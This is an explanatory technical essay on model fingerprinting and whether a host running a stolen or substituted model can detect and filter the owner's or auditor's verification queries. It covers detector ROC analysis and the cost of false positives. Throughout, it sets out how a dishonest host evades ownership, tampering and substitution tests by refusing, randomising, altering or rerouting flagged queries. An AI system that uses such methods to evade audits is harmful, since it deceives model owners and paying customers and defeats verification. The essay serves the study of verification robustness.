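# Whether a model host can detect and filter fingerprint queries, and what its false positives cost

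## Fingerprint queries and the host who wants to recognise them

A fingerprint query is an input that someone sends to an AI service to find out which model the service is running. The sender picks an input that makes one particular model give an answer other models would almost never give. Developers use such queries to look for stolen copies of their models, since a large model is very expensive to train but cheap to copy.

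People do sometimes copy language models without permission. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called miqu-1-70b to the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The head of the AI company Mistral later confirmed that it was an internal Mistral model leaked by a business partner's employee. The same year, another team released Llama3-V, a model derived without credit from a different group's MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, and withdrew it after public scrutiny. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) uses these two cases to illustrate the main risks, which are that a private model leaks or that someone breaks the licence of an open one.

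In both cases, anyone could download the copied weights (the numbers that training produces). A more careful thief keeps the weights on a private server and sells access through an API, an interface that takes in queries and returns answers. The owner can then only send queries and read the answers, like any other customer. Researchers call testing under this restriction black-box verification. In white-box verification, the tester can read the weights, but even that may not show whether one model was derived from another. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) compared Meta's LLaMA2 7B with other models of similar design and found one descendant of LLaMA2 whose weights were further from the original than those of three unrelated models.

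### An abstract picture and a scrambled message

An image classifier gives every picture one label from a fixed list. In *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018) assigned random labels to 100 abstract images and trained a classifier on them alongside its normal training pictures. One image got the label "automobile", which a classifier that had never trained on it would give only by luck. To test a suspect service, the owner sends the images and counts how many come back with the assigned label. Classifiers trained on these images matched on all of them, while other classifiers matched on 7% when there were ten possible labels and on 1% when there were a hundred.

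For language models, the fingerprint query is a secret prompt, and the owner checks for a fixed reply. In *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, the prompt is a jumble of classical Chinese, Japanese Pokémon names and random vocabulary, followed by the word "FINGERPRINT". The model learns to reply "ハリネズミ", Japanese for "hedgehog". A customer is unlikely to type this prompt by accident, but a host who reads the traffic would almost certainly notice it. Later designs therefore use ordinary sentences. In one example from *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Nasery, Hayase and colleagues, 2025), the prompt is "Proteins are the building blocks of life, and they play a vital role" and the fingerprinted model continues with "as enzymes in the body". This continuation is uncommon but sensible enough that another model might produce it, so a single match is weak evidence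 and the owner has to count matches over many prompts.

### Fingerprints found, fingerprints trained in, and watermarks

In all of these examples the owner changed the model before releasing it. The literature calls such fingerprints invasive, or more plainly, trained-in. For an intrinsic fingerprint, the owner leaves the weights unchanged and searches for inputs that already produce a peculiar response from the finished model. *SIF* (2026) traces this idea to image classifiers, where slightly perturbed pictures reveal where one model's boundary between two labels lies. For language models, the owner runs an automated search for a string of text that pushes the model towards an identifiable response.

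An intrinsic fingerprint cannot harm the model because it leaves the model unchanged. But the owner has to accept whatever queries the search finds, and these often look like gibberish. Training a fingerprint into the model takes some computation and may slightly reduce the model's quality, but it lets the owner choose both the query and the answer. This matters a lot when a host is looking for odd queries, because the owner can choose ones that look ordinary.

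Researchers don't agree on the terms. Adi and colleagues call their scheme a watermark. According to Xu and colleagues, "model fingerprinting" used to mean only the intrinsic kind, and they now apply it to both kinds. Lederer, Mayer and Rauber (2023), in *Identifying Appropriate Intellectual Property Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models*, reserve "fingerprinting" for marks that differ from copy to copy, which identify the recipient who leaked one. These distinctions hardly matter to a host who wants to avoid detection, because the owner tests the model with a secret query in every case.

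Text watermarking differs from fingerprinting. A watermark biases the model's choice of words so that a statistical test can later identify where a passage came from. The tester needs only the passage, so there is no secret query for a host to catch. In *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, an LLM Fingerprinting Technique*, Russinovich, Cai and Salem (2024) explain that watermarking traces text back to a model, while fingerprinting tests whether a given system derives from a known model. Some owners combine the two by training a model to watermark its answers on a chosen subject, such as medicine, and then asking a suspect service medical questions. This counts as fingerprinting because the owner wants to identify the model, not the text.

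### Ownership, tampering and substitution

Secret queries serve three kinds of test, and a host has to behave differently to pass each of them.

In an ownership test, a model's owner checks whether someone else's service runs that model or one derived from it. Answers that match the owner's model are evidence against the host. A thief will probably have modified the model, perhaps by training it further on new data, so the answers used to identify it have to survive such changes.

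A tampering test lets an owner who has handed a model to a cloud provider to run check whether the provider has altered it. *VerIDeep* (2018) describes an early version. The owner uses a clean local copy to compute "sensitive samples", inputs whose outputs change if anyone modifies the model, then sends them to the provider and compares the answers. A mismatch is evidence that the provider altered the model. Ownership queries, by contrast, should still produce the same outputs after the model is modified.

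In a substitution test, the person asking is often a customer or an auditor. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) defines model substitution as covertly serving a different model from the one advertised and billed. The motive is usually cost, since a smaller or compressed model is cheaper to run. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found some evidence of this in *Real Money, Fake Models*. They identified 17 unofficial resellers of well-known language models, whose services had turned up in 187 academic papers. They tested 24 endpoints (each one model at one reseller) from three of these resellers, and 11 failed the fingerprint check. They treat a fingerprint that matches another model as support for substitution, not as proof of what is running.

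An ownership fingerprint is a poor test for model substitution. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* that designers want fingerprints to stay stable when the model changes, while an auditor wants to detect the change. Their own test uses ordinary prompts, partly because a provider who recognised test queries could send just those to the real model. For each prompt, the auditor gets one answer from the service and generates many from a trusted copy of the claimed model. A scoring rule then ranks the service's answer among the trusted ones. If the two models are the same, the ranks should spread evenly over many prompts.

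### What the host knows and controls

*Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) gives a threat model for ownership tests, which states what the attacker, here the host, knows and can do. The host has the weights and can study, run or change the model offline. It knows the published fingerprinting method, but not the random choices that produced the owner's queries. It has no other model of the same quality to answer with. Because it runs the service, it sees every query and controls every reply.

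A host that knows the fingerprinting method can try to detect the owner's queries even if the owner keeps them secret. It can run the same algorithm to generate any number of its own fingerprint queries, which will probably resemble the owner's. It can then use them to build a detector, which is a rule or trained classifier that scores each incoming query and flags those above a threshold.

Some papers assume the host knows less. In *Construction-Driven Injection* (2026), the host may suspect that a fingerprint exists and block abnormal-looking inputs, but does not know what form the fingerprint takes. In *The Shape of Ownership* (2026), the host knows the general design but not the private queries or the settings of the owner's test. A host that does not know the method can only filter for generally unusual inputs, so its filter is easier to evade than one designed for that method.

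The owner's position is weaker. According to Russinovich and colleagues, the owner can reach the model only through its API, can send only a limited number of queries because each one costs money and services cap their rate, and must prove the case to outsiders by a procedure they can repeat. That last requirement reduces the secrecy that fingerprinting depends on, because other hosts can block any query shown in a dispute. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues assume that in the worst case a fingerprint is useless after one test, which is one reason they want many of them. They fitted 24,576 into a single model.

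The assumption that the host has no equally good model matters because a host who had one, and was free to use it, could serve it to everybody and would have no reason to steal. Nasery, Contente and colleagues make a similar point about a host who uses a second model to rephrase every answer. If the second model must be as good as the stolen one, they write, this "defeats the purpose" of the theft.

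The assumption also means that the host's false positives reduce the quality of its service. When the detector flags a genuine query from an ordinary customer, the host can't safely return the stolen model's normal answer, because for all the host knows, the query came from the model's owner. The customer gets a worse answer instead, and how much worse depends on the gap in quality between the stolen model and the best substitute the host can get. If there were no gap, the host could flag queries freely without customers seeing a drop in quality.

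The assumption can fail in at least two ways. *Have You Stolen My Model?* (Hitaj and Mancini, 2018) considers a host who has stolen several good classifiers from different owners and returns whichever label gets the most votes. Only one of the classifiers was trained on any given owner's trigger images, so the others usually outvote it, and the host doesn't need a detector. The second failure can arise in any tampering test, because the provider received the original model from its owner. *The Fingerprinting Paradox* (Hoque, Riya and colleagues, 2026) allows the provider to keep a copy of the original to answer flagged queries, while the altered version answers all other queries. A host in a substitution test may be able to do the same if it has access to the model it claims to sell.

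### Four things to do with a flagged query

Filtering is what the host does after the detector flags a query. The four main options leave different traces for the owner.

- Refuse. The owner sees an error message or a polite refusal and gets no match. The drawback is that a refusal can look suspicious, as Hitaj and Mancini note. Language models decline some requests anyway, so a few refusals may pass without comment. A classifier that labels every other picture has less of an excuse.
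- Answer at random. Hitaj and Mancini prefer this for classifiers. With *l* possible labels the owner's expected label comes up once in *l* tries, so one time in ten for a model that reads handwritten digits and one in a thousand for a model with a thousand labels. The owner sees roughly what an innocent model would have produced. The trick carries over badly to language models, where a random string of words would look like a fault.
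- Alter the answer. The host lets the stolen model reply but blocks the words it is most inclined to produce. In a toy example from Nasery, Contente and colleagues, the query is "What is the capital of France?" and the expected reply is "Paris", so the host stops the model from opening with "Paris" or close variants. The owner sees a reply without the expected opening. An owner who searches the whole reply for the keyword may still find it further on.
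- Reroute. The host sends the query to a different model. In an ownership test the owner sees a normal answer from an unrelated and probably weaker model, and finds no match. In a tampering or substitution test the host sends the query to the original model, and the tester sees exactly the right answer.

The first three options help only a host who is trying to avoid a match. In a tampering test, the owner is looking for a mismatch, which a random or altered answer is likely to produce, and a refusal is at best a missing answer. A host facing this test needs to reroute the queries to the original model, so it must have access to that model.

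### The host's false positives and the owner's

"False positive" means two unrelated mistakes in this literature, and papers seldom specify which. The host makes one of them when its detector flags a genuine query, and customers bear the consequences. The host's false-positive rate is the share of genuine queries that are flagged. It trades off against recall, the share of fingerprint queries that the detector catches.

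The owner's mistake is a false ownership claim: concluding that an unrelated model is the owner's. An innocent company bears the consequences of that one. The rate depends on how many matches the owner demands. Russinovich and colleagues send ten questions and claim ownership if at least two answers match. They assume that an unrelated model hits any one expected answer by luck with probability 0.001, which gives a false-claim probability of

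1 − (0.999)^10 − 10 × 0.001 × (0.999)^9 ≈ 0.000045,

or about one in 22,000. An owner can afford to be satisfied with two matches because lucky ones are so rare. With fingerprints that read like ordinary sentences luck plays a larger part, and the owner needs more matches for the same confidence. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues choose the first word of each expected answer at random from *k* candidates, so an unrelated model should match with probability at most 1/*k*. If the owner sends *M* queries and demands *m* matches, with *m* above *M*/*k*, the probability of a false claim is at most exp(−(2/*M*)(*m* − *M*/*k*)²). For *k* = 3 and ten matches out of ten, that bound is about one in 7,000.

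In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026), a study of services that pass customers' requests on to language models, a false positive is an honest service that the auditor wrongly rejects. A low false-positive figure for the auditor therefore doesn't measure how many customers a filtering host would turn away.

A claimant may also falsely claim a rival's model by picking questions after the fact to suit it. Russinovich and colleagues guard against this by computing each expected answer from a cryptographic hash of the whole set of questions and possible answers. Changing one question reshuffles all the expected answers, so a claimant can't tailor them to the rival model's existing outputs.

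## How detection is scored: recall, false-positive rate and the ROC curve

Suppose a host tests its detector on 100 fingerprint queries it generated and 10,000 genuine queries from its logs. The detector flags 95 of the fingerprint queries and 200 of the genuine ones, so its recall is 95% and its false-positive rate (FPR) is 2%.

Precision is the share of flagged queries that are fingerprint queries. Here it is 95 out of 295, or 32%, but that figure depends on the mix of queries in the trial. If only one query in 10,000 of the live traffic comes from an owner, the same detector flags about 210 genuine queries for every fingerprint query it catches, and precision falls below 0.5%. Recall and FPR don't depend on the mix, which is why Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) prefer them in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*. They study a different detection problem, guessing whether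 a model's training data included a given record, but the same reasoning applies to a host, which can't know how often an owner is testing it.

Low precision is a less serious problem for the host than it would be for an investigator who had to follow up every alert. The host only gives flagged queries a different answer, which affects 2% of its customers' queries whether precision is 32% or 0.5%.

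Many papers report the evasion rate, usually called the "attack success rate". This is the share of fingerprint queries that fail to verify once the host filters, and it can be lower than recall. For example, if the host of a ten-label classifier answers flagged queries with random labels, one flagged fingerprint query in ten still gets the expected label by chance, so 95% recall gives an evasion rate of 85.5%.

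The owner's test also has a recall and an FPR. *Queries, Representation & Detection* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) reports recall at 5% FPR, where the items counted are suspect models and a false positive is a false ownership claim.

### Scoring a detector over all thresholds

A lower threshold catches more fingerprint queries but also flags more genuine ones. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting recall against the false-positive rate at every threshold. It starts at the bottom left, where the host flags nothing, and ends at the top right, where it flags everything. Flagging at random gives the diagonal between those corners. A perfect detector's curve goes straight up the left side and then along the top.

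The area under the curve, or AUC, is 0.5 for random flagging and 1 for perfect detection. *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers*, a review of medical testing, gives two interpretations of the AUC. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case (here, a fingerprint query) scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one (a genuine query). It is also the average recall over all false-positive rates from 0 to 100%, including those at thresholds no host would use because they flag most of its customers.

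To run a filter, the host has to choose one threshold. A common choice is the one that maximises Youden's J, which is recall minus FPR, or the height of the ROC curve above the diagonal. Balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of genuine queries not flagged, carries the same information because it equals (1 + J)/2. Plain accuracy would be misleading here. If one query in 10,000 were a fingerprint query, a host that flagged nothing would have an accuracy of 99.99% but a balanced accuracy of 50%. Hoque and colleagues use J to set the thresholds of some of their detectors, and report balanced accuracy because they expect fingerprint queries to be rare.

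Youden's J treats a percentage point of recall as worth exactly a percentage point of FPR. A host might value them very differently, and it can instead fix the FPR it will accept and measure the recall at that rate. To do this, it sets the threshold at, say, the 99th percentile of scores from a sample of genuine queries and counts the fingerprint queries above it. *SoK* (Zhao, Gunn and colleagues, 2024), a survey of watermarks for AI-generated content, describes reporting recall at a fixed low FPR, such as 0.1%, as standard practice in that field.

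A host's actual FPR can differ slightly from its target. Hoque and colleagues built a combined detector from five classifiers, each trained on one method of making queries for tampering tests. They aimed for an overall FPR of 5% and allowed each classifier 1%. On test images, the combined FPR ranged from 2.8% to 5.7%, depending on the model and dataset.

### What an AUC of 0.95 can cost

An AUC of 0.95 sounds close to perfect. To see what it might mean for customers, suppose that the scores of genuine queries follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that fingerprint scores follow one with the same spread and mean *d*. Pick one query of each kind at random. The fingerprint score minus the genuine score is then normal with mean *d* and variance 1 + 1 = 2. The AUC is the probability that this difference is positive, so

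AUC = Φ(*d*/√2),

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*. For an AUC of 0.95, *d*/√2 has to be 1.645, which makes *d* = 2.326.

At threshold *t*, the FPR is 1 − Φ(*t*) and recall is Φ(*d* − *t*). Irwin and Hautus (2015), in *Lognormal Lorenz and normal receiver operating characteristic curves as mirror images*, eliminate *t* to get the ROC curve, recall = Φ(Φ⁻¹(FPR) + *d*).

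- To catch 95% of fingerprint queries, the host needs *t* = 2.326 − 1.645 = 0.681. About 25% of genuine queries score higher than that.
- To catch 99%, it needs *t* = 0, the middle of the genuine scores, and flags half of its customers' queries.
- To hold the FPR to 1%, it needs *t* = 2.326. That is the middle of the fingerprint scores, so half of the fingerprint queries get through.

The threshold with the highest J lies halfway between the two means. It gives 88% recall at 12% FPR, which still means mistreating a lot of genuine queries. At an AUC of 0.99, *d* rises to 3.290, and the host can get 95% recall with an FPR of about 5%. Increasing recall to 99% raises the FPR to about 17%.

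All of these figures depend on genuine and fingerprint scores having equal spread. Scores for fingerprint queries generated by one algorithm might vary less than those for genuine queries, or they might vary more if a batch contains a few obvious queries and many well-hidden ones. *Comparison of Semiparametric, Parametric, and Nonparametric ROC Analysis for Continuous Diagnostic Tests* gives the more general curve, recall = Φ(*a* + *b*Φ⁻¹(FPR)), where *b* is the genuine spread divided by the fingerprint spread and *a* is the gap between the means divided by the fingerprint spread. The AUC is then Φ(*a*/√(1 + *b*²)).

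Scores need not be normally distributed. A detector might catch 90% of fingerprint queries with no false positives and do no better than chance on the other 10%. Its ROC curve starts at 90% recall and rises in a straight line to the top right corner, so the area under the curve (AUC) is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. A detector that scores 90% of genuine queries below every fingerprint query, but can't tell the other 10% from fingerprint queries, also has an AUC of 0.95.

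| Detector with AUC 0.95 | FPR at 95% recall | FPR at 99% recall | Recall at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal scores, equal spread | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| Normal scores, genuine spread twice as wide | 15% | 25% | 16% |
| Normal scores, fingerprint spread twice as wide | 35% | 84% | 75% |
| Catches 90% of fingerprint queries for free, chance on the rest | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| Clears 90% of genuine queries for certain, chance on the rest | 9.5% | 9.9% | 10% |

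The fourth detector would suit a host that can pass the owner's test by catching 90% of fingerprint queries, but the fifth would be far better if the host had to catch 99%. The AUC doesn't show which of the two a host should choose.

Measured detectors show the same kind of gap. Against MiSentry, one of the methods for making tampering-test images, the combined detector of Hoque and colleagues had an AUC of 0.947 on one pairing of model and dataset. At the threshold they used, it caught 67.8% of the fingerprint queries at an FPR of 5.7%, somewhat worse than the 76% expected if fingerprint and genuine scores were normally distributed with equal spread. When they left MiSentry's images out of the training data in another trial, the AUC on one pairing was still 0.802, but recall was only 1.8% at an FPR of 2.7%. The host would have caught more fingerprint queries by flagging 2.7% of all queries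 at random. Most of the fingerprint queries in that pairing must have scored higher than a typical genuine image, but very few scored higher than the highest-scoring genuine images.

Researchers who study membership inference, which tests whether a record was in a model's training data, ran into this earlier. Carlini and colleagues tested a simple attack that guesses yes if the model makes little error on the record. It did no better than chance at any FPR below 20%, even though its balanced accuracy was 60%. *ImpMIA* (2025) compares two attacks that both have an AUC of about 0.81, and finds that one identifies many more training records than the other at very low FPR. Both papers recommend judging an attack by its recall at low FPR, because a privacy attacker wants to be sure about the records it names, even if it misses most of the others.

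A host may have the opposite priority, since a few missed fingerprint queries can be enough to expose it. The simple attack that Carlini and colleagues dismissed correctly identified all of the 1% of records with the largest errors as coming from outside the training data. A similar detector would let a host clear some genuine queries with confidence. *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (2026) proposes measuring the share of negatives that a detector correctly identifies at a fixed, low rate of misses. For a host, this means reporting the FPR at a fixed recall of, say, 99%. Fingerprinting papers would be easier to use if they reported this number.

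### A limit that applies to every detector

A better detector can improve on a poor curve, but the overlap between fingerprint and genuine queries limits how much. The standard measure of this overlap is the total variation distance (TV). *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) defines TV as the largest difference, over all sets of possible queries, between the probability that a fingerprint query falls in the set and the probability that a genuine query does. TV is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap.

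The queries that a detector flags are one such set. The probability that a fingerprint query falls in it is the recall, and the probability that a genuine query does is the FPR. So for any detector at any threshold,

recall − FPR ≤ TV.

If the owner draws its fingerprint queries from the same distribution as ordinary traffic, the total variation distance between the two is 0, and to catch 95% of the fingerprint queries, a host must also flag at least 95% of its customers' queries. If the distance is 0.5, 95% recall requires a false-positive rate of at least 45%.

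*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) turns this into a limit on the AUC. The paper is about telling AI-written text from human text, but its proof holds for any two distributions. Write *x* for the FPR. Recall can't exceed *x* + TV, and it can't exceed 1, so the whole curve lies under the lower of those two lines. The part of the unit square above them is a right-angled triangle whose two short sides both have length 1 − TV. Subtracting its area gives

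AUC ≤ 1 − (1 − TV)²/2 = 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

A TV of 0.2 therefore caps the AUC at 0.68, and an AUC of 0.95 requires a TV of at least 0.68. The limit on recall is often more informative than the limit on AUC. To catch more than 90% of fingerprint queries while flagging fewer than 1% of genuine ones, the host needs a TV above 0.89, so the two distributions must hardly overlap.

The best possible detector scores a query by its likelihood ratio, how many times more probable the query is under the fingerprint distribution than under the genuine one. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other score gives higher recall at the same FPR. If the host flags every query with a ratio above 1, recall minus FPR equals TV. A real host doesn't know these probabilities, so it trains a classifier to approximate them.

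This makes good detection results more informative than bad ones. A detector with 95% recall at 2% FPR shows that TV is at least 0.93, apart from sampling error, whereas a poor result may only mean that the detector is weak. In *How to Prove Your Model Belongs to You*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2019) made fingerprint images that looked almost identical to ordinary ones. A small three-layer detector got an AUC of 0.5 on them, and a detector built on the early layers of a larger image classifier got 0.65, which already implies a TV of at least 0.16. These two trials don't show how well a better detector would have done. For tampering tests, Hoque and colleagues prove a minimum TV that follows from how sensitive the queries are to changes in the model.

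The limit also depends on whether the host scores each query separately or scores everything an account sends together. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) shows that if the TV for one sample is above zero, the TV between batches of independent samples approaches 1 as the batches grow. In the normal example, a weak detector with *d* = 1 has an AUC of 0.76 on single queries. If an account sends ten independent fingerprint queries and nothing else, the host can average their scores, which multiplies *d* by √10 and raises the AUC to about 0.99. An owner can make this harder by spreading the queries over several accounts and mixing them with ordinary ones. Hoque and colleagues did not use account history or query timing in their detectors, but they note that a real provider could use both.

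### Test sets and real traffic

Researchers usually measure recall and FPR on a test set they built themselves, which can differ from a host's real traffic in ways that make the detector look better than it is.

Li and colleagues trained their detectors on equal numbers of fingerprint and clean images. This balance doesn't distort the ROC curve, but it inflates precision. For example, a detector with 95% recall and a 2% FPR has 98% precision on a balanced set. The balance also affects the threshold. A classifier trained on balanced data that flags any query with an estimated probability above 50% of being a fingerprint query is, in effect, maximising J. It therefore gives the two error rates equal weight, even if the host would weight them differently.

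A bigger worry, I would have thought for most services, is that the genuine examples are too easy.

Test sets tend to consist of clean benchmark images or well-formed prompts, while customers also send blurred photos, half-finished sentences, computer code and text that mixes several languages. A detector that looks for unusual inputs will flag many of these. Suppose it flags 1% of ordinary queries and 40% of odd ones, and odd ones make up 5% of the traffic. The overall FPR is then about 3%, three times the figure from a clean test set, and two-thirds of the false positives fall on that 5%. Zhao and colleagues warn of the same problem in watermark detection, where a detector can meet its stated FPR on some content but flag other kinds disproportionately. Testing on the kind of input the detector will receive addresses this problem. *The Shape of Ownership* does this for the owner's error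 by calibrating its ownership test on mathematics problems like those the owner will send, instead of on general instructions.

Test sets can also be too small to measure a very low FPR. If a detector flags none of *n* independent genuine queries, the true FPR could still be as high as about 3/*n* (at 95% confidence). With 500 queries, that is 0.6%. Showing that the FPR is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 genuine queries with no false positives, and showing that it is below 0.01% takes about 30,000. Hoque and colleagues report an FPR of 0.0% for several of their detectors, but how far above zero the true rate could be depends on how many genuine queries they tested. *The Shape of Ownership* also reports no false positives in its calibration, and uses an upper bound above zero to allow for the limited sample.

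If a detector catches all 100 fingerprint queries in a test, we can say with 95% confidence that its recall is at least 97%. That may not be enough for a host that needs to catch every one.

A host can estimate the false-positive rate more easily than a researcher can, because it can run the detector on millions of its customers' queries and measure the fraction flagged. Nearly all of those queries are genuine, so that fraction is close to the true rate. Recall is harder for the host to estimate, because it can test only on fingerprint queries it made itself and can't check whether the owner's secret ones resemble them.

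## What a false positive costs the host, and how much recall it needs

A host can pass any ownership test by giving the same answer to every query. Russinovich and colleagues concede that no black-box fingerprint survives this, but nobody would pay for such a service. What matters is how much quality a host has to give up in order to pass. The argument that false positives protect the owner has five steps:

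1. To pass the test, the host has to catch nearly all of the owner's fingerprint queries.
2. To catch nearly all of them, it has to set a low threshold.
3. At a low threshold, its detector also flags many genuine queries.
4. The customers who sent those queries get worse answers.
5. A stolen model is worth only as much as the service the host can sell with it, so worse answers defeat the purpose of the theft.

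Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2020), in *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction*, say the attacker faces a "no free lunch" situation. In their experiments, a filter that caught nearly every trigger image lowered a stolen classifier's accuracy by about seven percentage points.

The argument doesn't always hold. Nasery, Contente and colleagues caught nearly all of the gibberish queries that automated searches produce, with little or no loss on ordinary benchmarks. Those queries scored so differently from genuine ones that the host could keep its threshold high. Where the scores overlap, the outcome depends on how many fingerprint queries the host can miss without letting the owner claim ownership. The owner sets that number when it chooses its rule for making a claim.

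### How the owner's rule sets the required recall

Suppose the owner sends *n* queries and claims ownership if at least *m* match. Assume for now that the detector catches each query independently with probability *r*, that every query it misses produces a match, and that no flagged query does. The number of matches then follows a binomial distribution with *n* trials and probability 1 − *r*, and the host avoids the claim if there are fewer than *m* matches.

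If one match is enough, the host has to catch all *n* queries, which happens with probability *r*ⁿ. For a 95% chance of passing a test of eight queries, it needs

*r* = 0.95^(1/8) ≈ 0.994.

A detector with 95% recall would pass only 66% of the time. If scores are normally distributed with equal spread, as in the earlier examples, 99.4% recall means a false positive rate of about 56% at an AUC of 0.95 and 21% at 0.99.

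If four of the eight have to match, the host can miss three. The required recall is then the *r* that solves

Σ C(8, *i*) (1 − *r*)^*i* *r*^(8−*i*) = 0.95, summed over *i* = 0 to 3,

which is about 0.81. At an AUC of 0.95 the FPR falls from 56% to about 7%. The detector hasn't changed at all; the host can simply use a much higher threshold.

Published rules fall between these two. Russinovich and colleagues require two matches out of ten and assume that a fingerprinted model gives the expected answer 90% of the time. Under that rule, a host needs about 96% recall, which means an FPR of 28% at an AUC of 0.95 and 6% at 0.99. *The Shape of Ownership* requires 22 matches out of 100. If every unfiltered answer carried the fingerprint, the host would need about 85% recall.

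The owner can also test more than once, with different queries each time. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026), for example, draws the 20 queries for each test from a pool prepared in advance. To have a 95% chance of passing ten independent tests of eight queries each, the host needs 99.94% recall if one match is enough and 90% if four are needed. At an AUC of 0.95, the corresponding FPRs are 81% and 15%. A host that expects regular testing therefore has to wrongly flag far more customer queries than one that expects a single test.

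### When the assumptions fail

Queries made by one algorithm often resemble each other, so a detector that misses one may well miss the rest. In the extreme case, it catches all eight or misses all eight. The host then passes with probability *r* whatever the rule, so it needs 95% recall to pass 95% of the time. Correlation between detections therefore helps the host against a lenient rule, such as one match, which would require 99.4% recall if detections were independent, but hurts it against a stricter rule, such as four matches, which would require only 81%.

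Correlated misses are likely when the host has trained its detector on the wrong examples. *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (2026) tries a simple trained detector against substitution tests. A small neural network memorises past fingerprint queries, and the host sends any query the network flags to the strong model that customers think they are using. On queries held out of training, this succeeded between 7% and 70% of the time, depending on the test and the model. The rates were lowest for a test that uses ordinary chat prompts, which have little in common for the network to memorise.

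The owner may be able to evade the host's detector. If it knows roughly how a host would build one, it can build its own, generate many queries and send only those with the lowest scores. The host's recall on those queries could be much lower than on the ones it generated for its own trials.

A query that gets past the filter may still fail to match, because further training by the thief can erase some fingerprints. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues put 8,192 fingerprints into a model and found that a little over 60% still worked after further training on a standard set of instructions. If each unfiltered query matches with probability 0.6, the recall needed against a one-match rule falls only from 99.4% to 98.9%. Against a rule that requires four matches in eight queries, it falls from 81% to 68%, and the FPR at an AUC of 0.95 falls from 7% to 3%.

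A detector may also catch the most useful queries more often than the others. Hoque and colleagues measured this for tampering tests, where a useful query is one whose label changes when someone modifies the model. They tested two methods of making such queries, PublicCheck and MiSentry. If being caught were independent of being useful, 0.55% of PublicCheck's queries and 0.82% of MiSentry's would both escape the detector and reveal the modification. The measured figures were 0.38% and 0.61%. When they used a detector trained on MiSentry's queries to filter PublicCheck's, the measured figure was slightly higher than predicted, 22.8% against 22.0%. The independence formula therefore gives a reasonable first estimate, but it can overestimate the owner's success, with the measured figure as much as a third below the prediction.

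### Why owners don't settle for one match

A one-match rule is the hardest for the host to evade, but it also carries the highest risk of falsely accusing a company. That risk depends on how often an unrelated model gives the expected answer by luck. The table compares a chance of 0.1% per query, which Russinovich and colleagues assume for their fingerprints, with 10%, the chance of guessing the right label out of ten.

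| Matches needed out of 8 | Recall the host needs | FPR at AUC 0.95 | FPR at AUC 0.99 | False claims if luck is 0.1% per query | False claims if luck is 10% per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.4% | 56% | 21% | 0.8% | 57% |
| 2 | 95.4% | 26% | 5% | 0.003% | 19% |
| 4 | 81% | 7% | 0.8% | negligible | 0.5% |
| 7 | 47% | 0.8% | 0.04% | negligible | under 0.0001% |

With peculiar answers, the owner can require only two matches out of eight and still make almost no false claims. With ten labels, lucky matches are more common, so the owner must require at least four. The host then needs lower recall, which makes its task much easier and is a disadvantage of fingerprints that read like ordinary text.

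*Evolutionary Trigger Set Generation for DNN Black-Box Watermarking* (2019) makes the same point about trigger images. The model's owner allows at most Δ wrong answers out of *N*, and passing this test proves little if unrelated classifiers would often pass too. The paper's calculation assumes that an unrelated model's answers are independent across images. If they aren't, because the images resemble each other, false claims will be more common than the formula predicts.

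Sending more queries makes false claims rarer and raises the recall the host needs. If an unrelated model has a 10% chance of matching each query, a rule of 22 matches in 100 gives a false claim about once in 3,200 tests, compared with once in 200 for four matches in eight. The recall the host needs rises from 81% to 85%. *FIT-Print* (2025) shows that sending more queries works even when the fingerprint is a string of bits and an unrelated model gets each one right half the time. With 100 bits, the owner can tolerate 30 wrong ones and make a false claim only about once in 25,000 tests.

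A large enough test can expose a host that misses even a small share of queries. Jia and colleagues test whether the match rate is significantly higher than chance, rather than requiring a fixed number of matches, and find that 30 queries are enough if the rate is above 23%. If a host catches 85% of trigger images and gives them random labels out of ten, the match rate is 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.1 = 23.5%, so 30 queries would typically expose it. At 95% recall the match rate falls to 14.5%, and by my calculation the owner needs about 170 queries. Sending that many also raises the risk that the host notices the customer.

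The owner also has to decide what counts as a match. Nasery, Contente and colleagues describe a range of options, from requiring the reply to begin with the exact expected text to accepting a keyword anywhere in it. Accepting a keyword makes it harder for the host to prevent a match, but it also makes an unrelated model more likely to match by accident.

### The harm done by each flagged query

The quality the host loses is

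loss = FPR × harm per flagged genuine query.

If we measure quality by the share of correct answers, the harm is *a* − *b*, where *a* is how often the stolen model would have answered the flagged genuine queries correctly and *b* is how often the customer gets a correct answer after filtering.

Suppose a service has ten possible answers to each question. The stolen model is right 90% of the time, and the best model the host could use legally is right 75% of the time. Suppose also that altering an answer leaves it right 60% of the time, and that flagged questions are no harder than the others.

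| What the host does with flagged queries | Harm per flagged query | Loss at 10% FPR | FPR at which the theft stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 90 points | 9 points | 17% |
| Answer at random | 80 points | 8 points | 19% |
| Alter the answer | 30 points | 3 points | 50% |
| Reroute to the legal model | 15 points | 1.5 points | 100% |
| Reroute to the owner's original (tampering test) | none | none | never |

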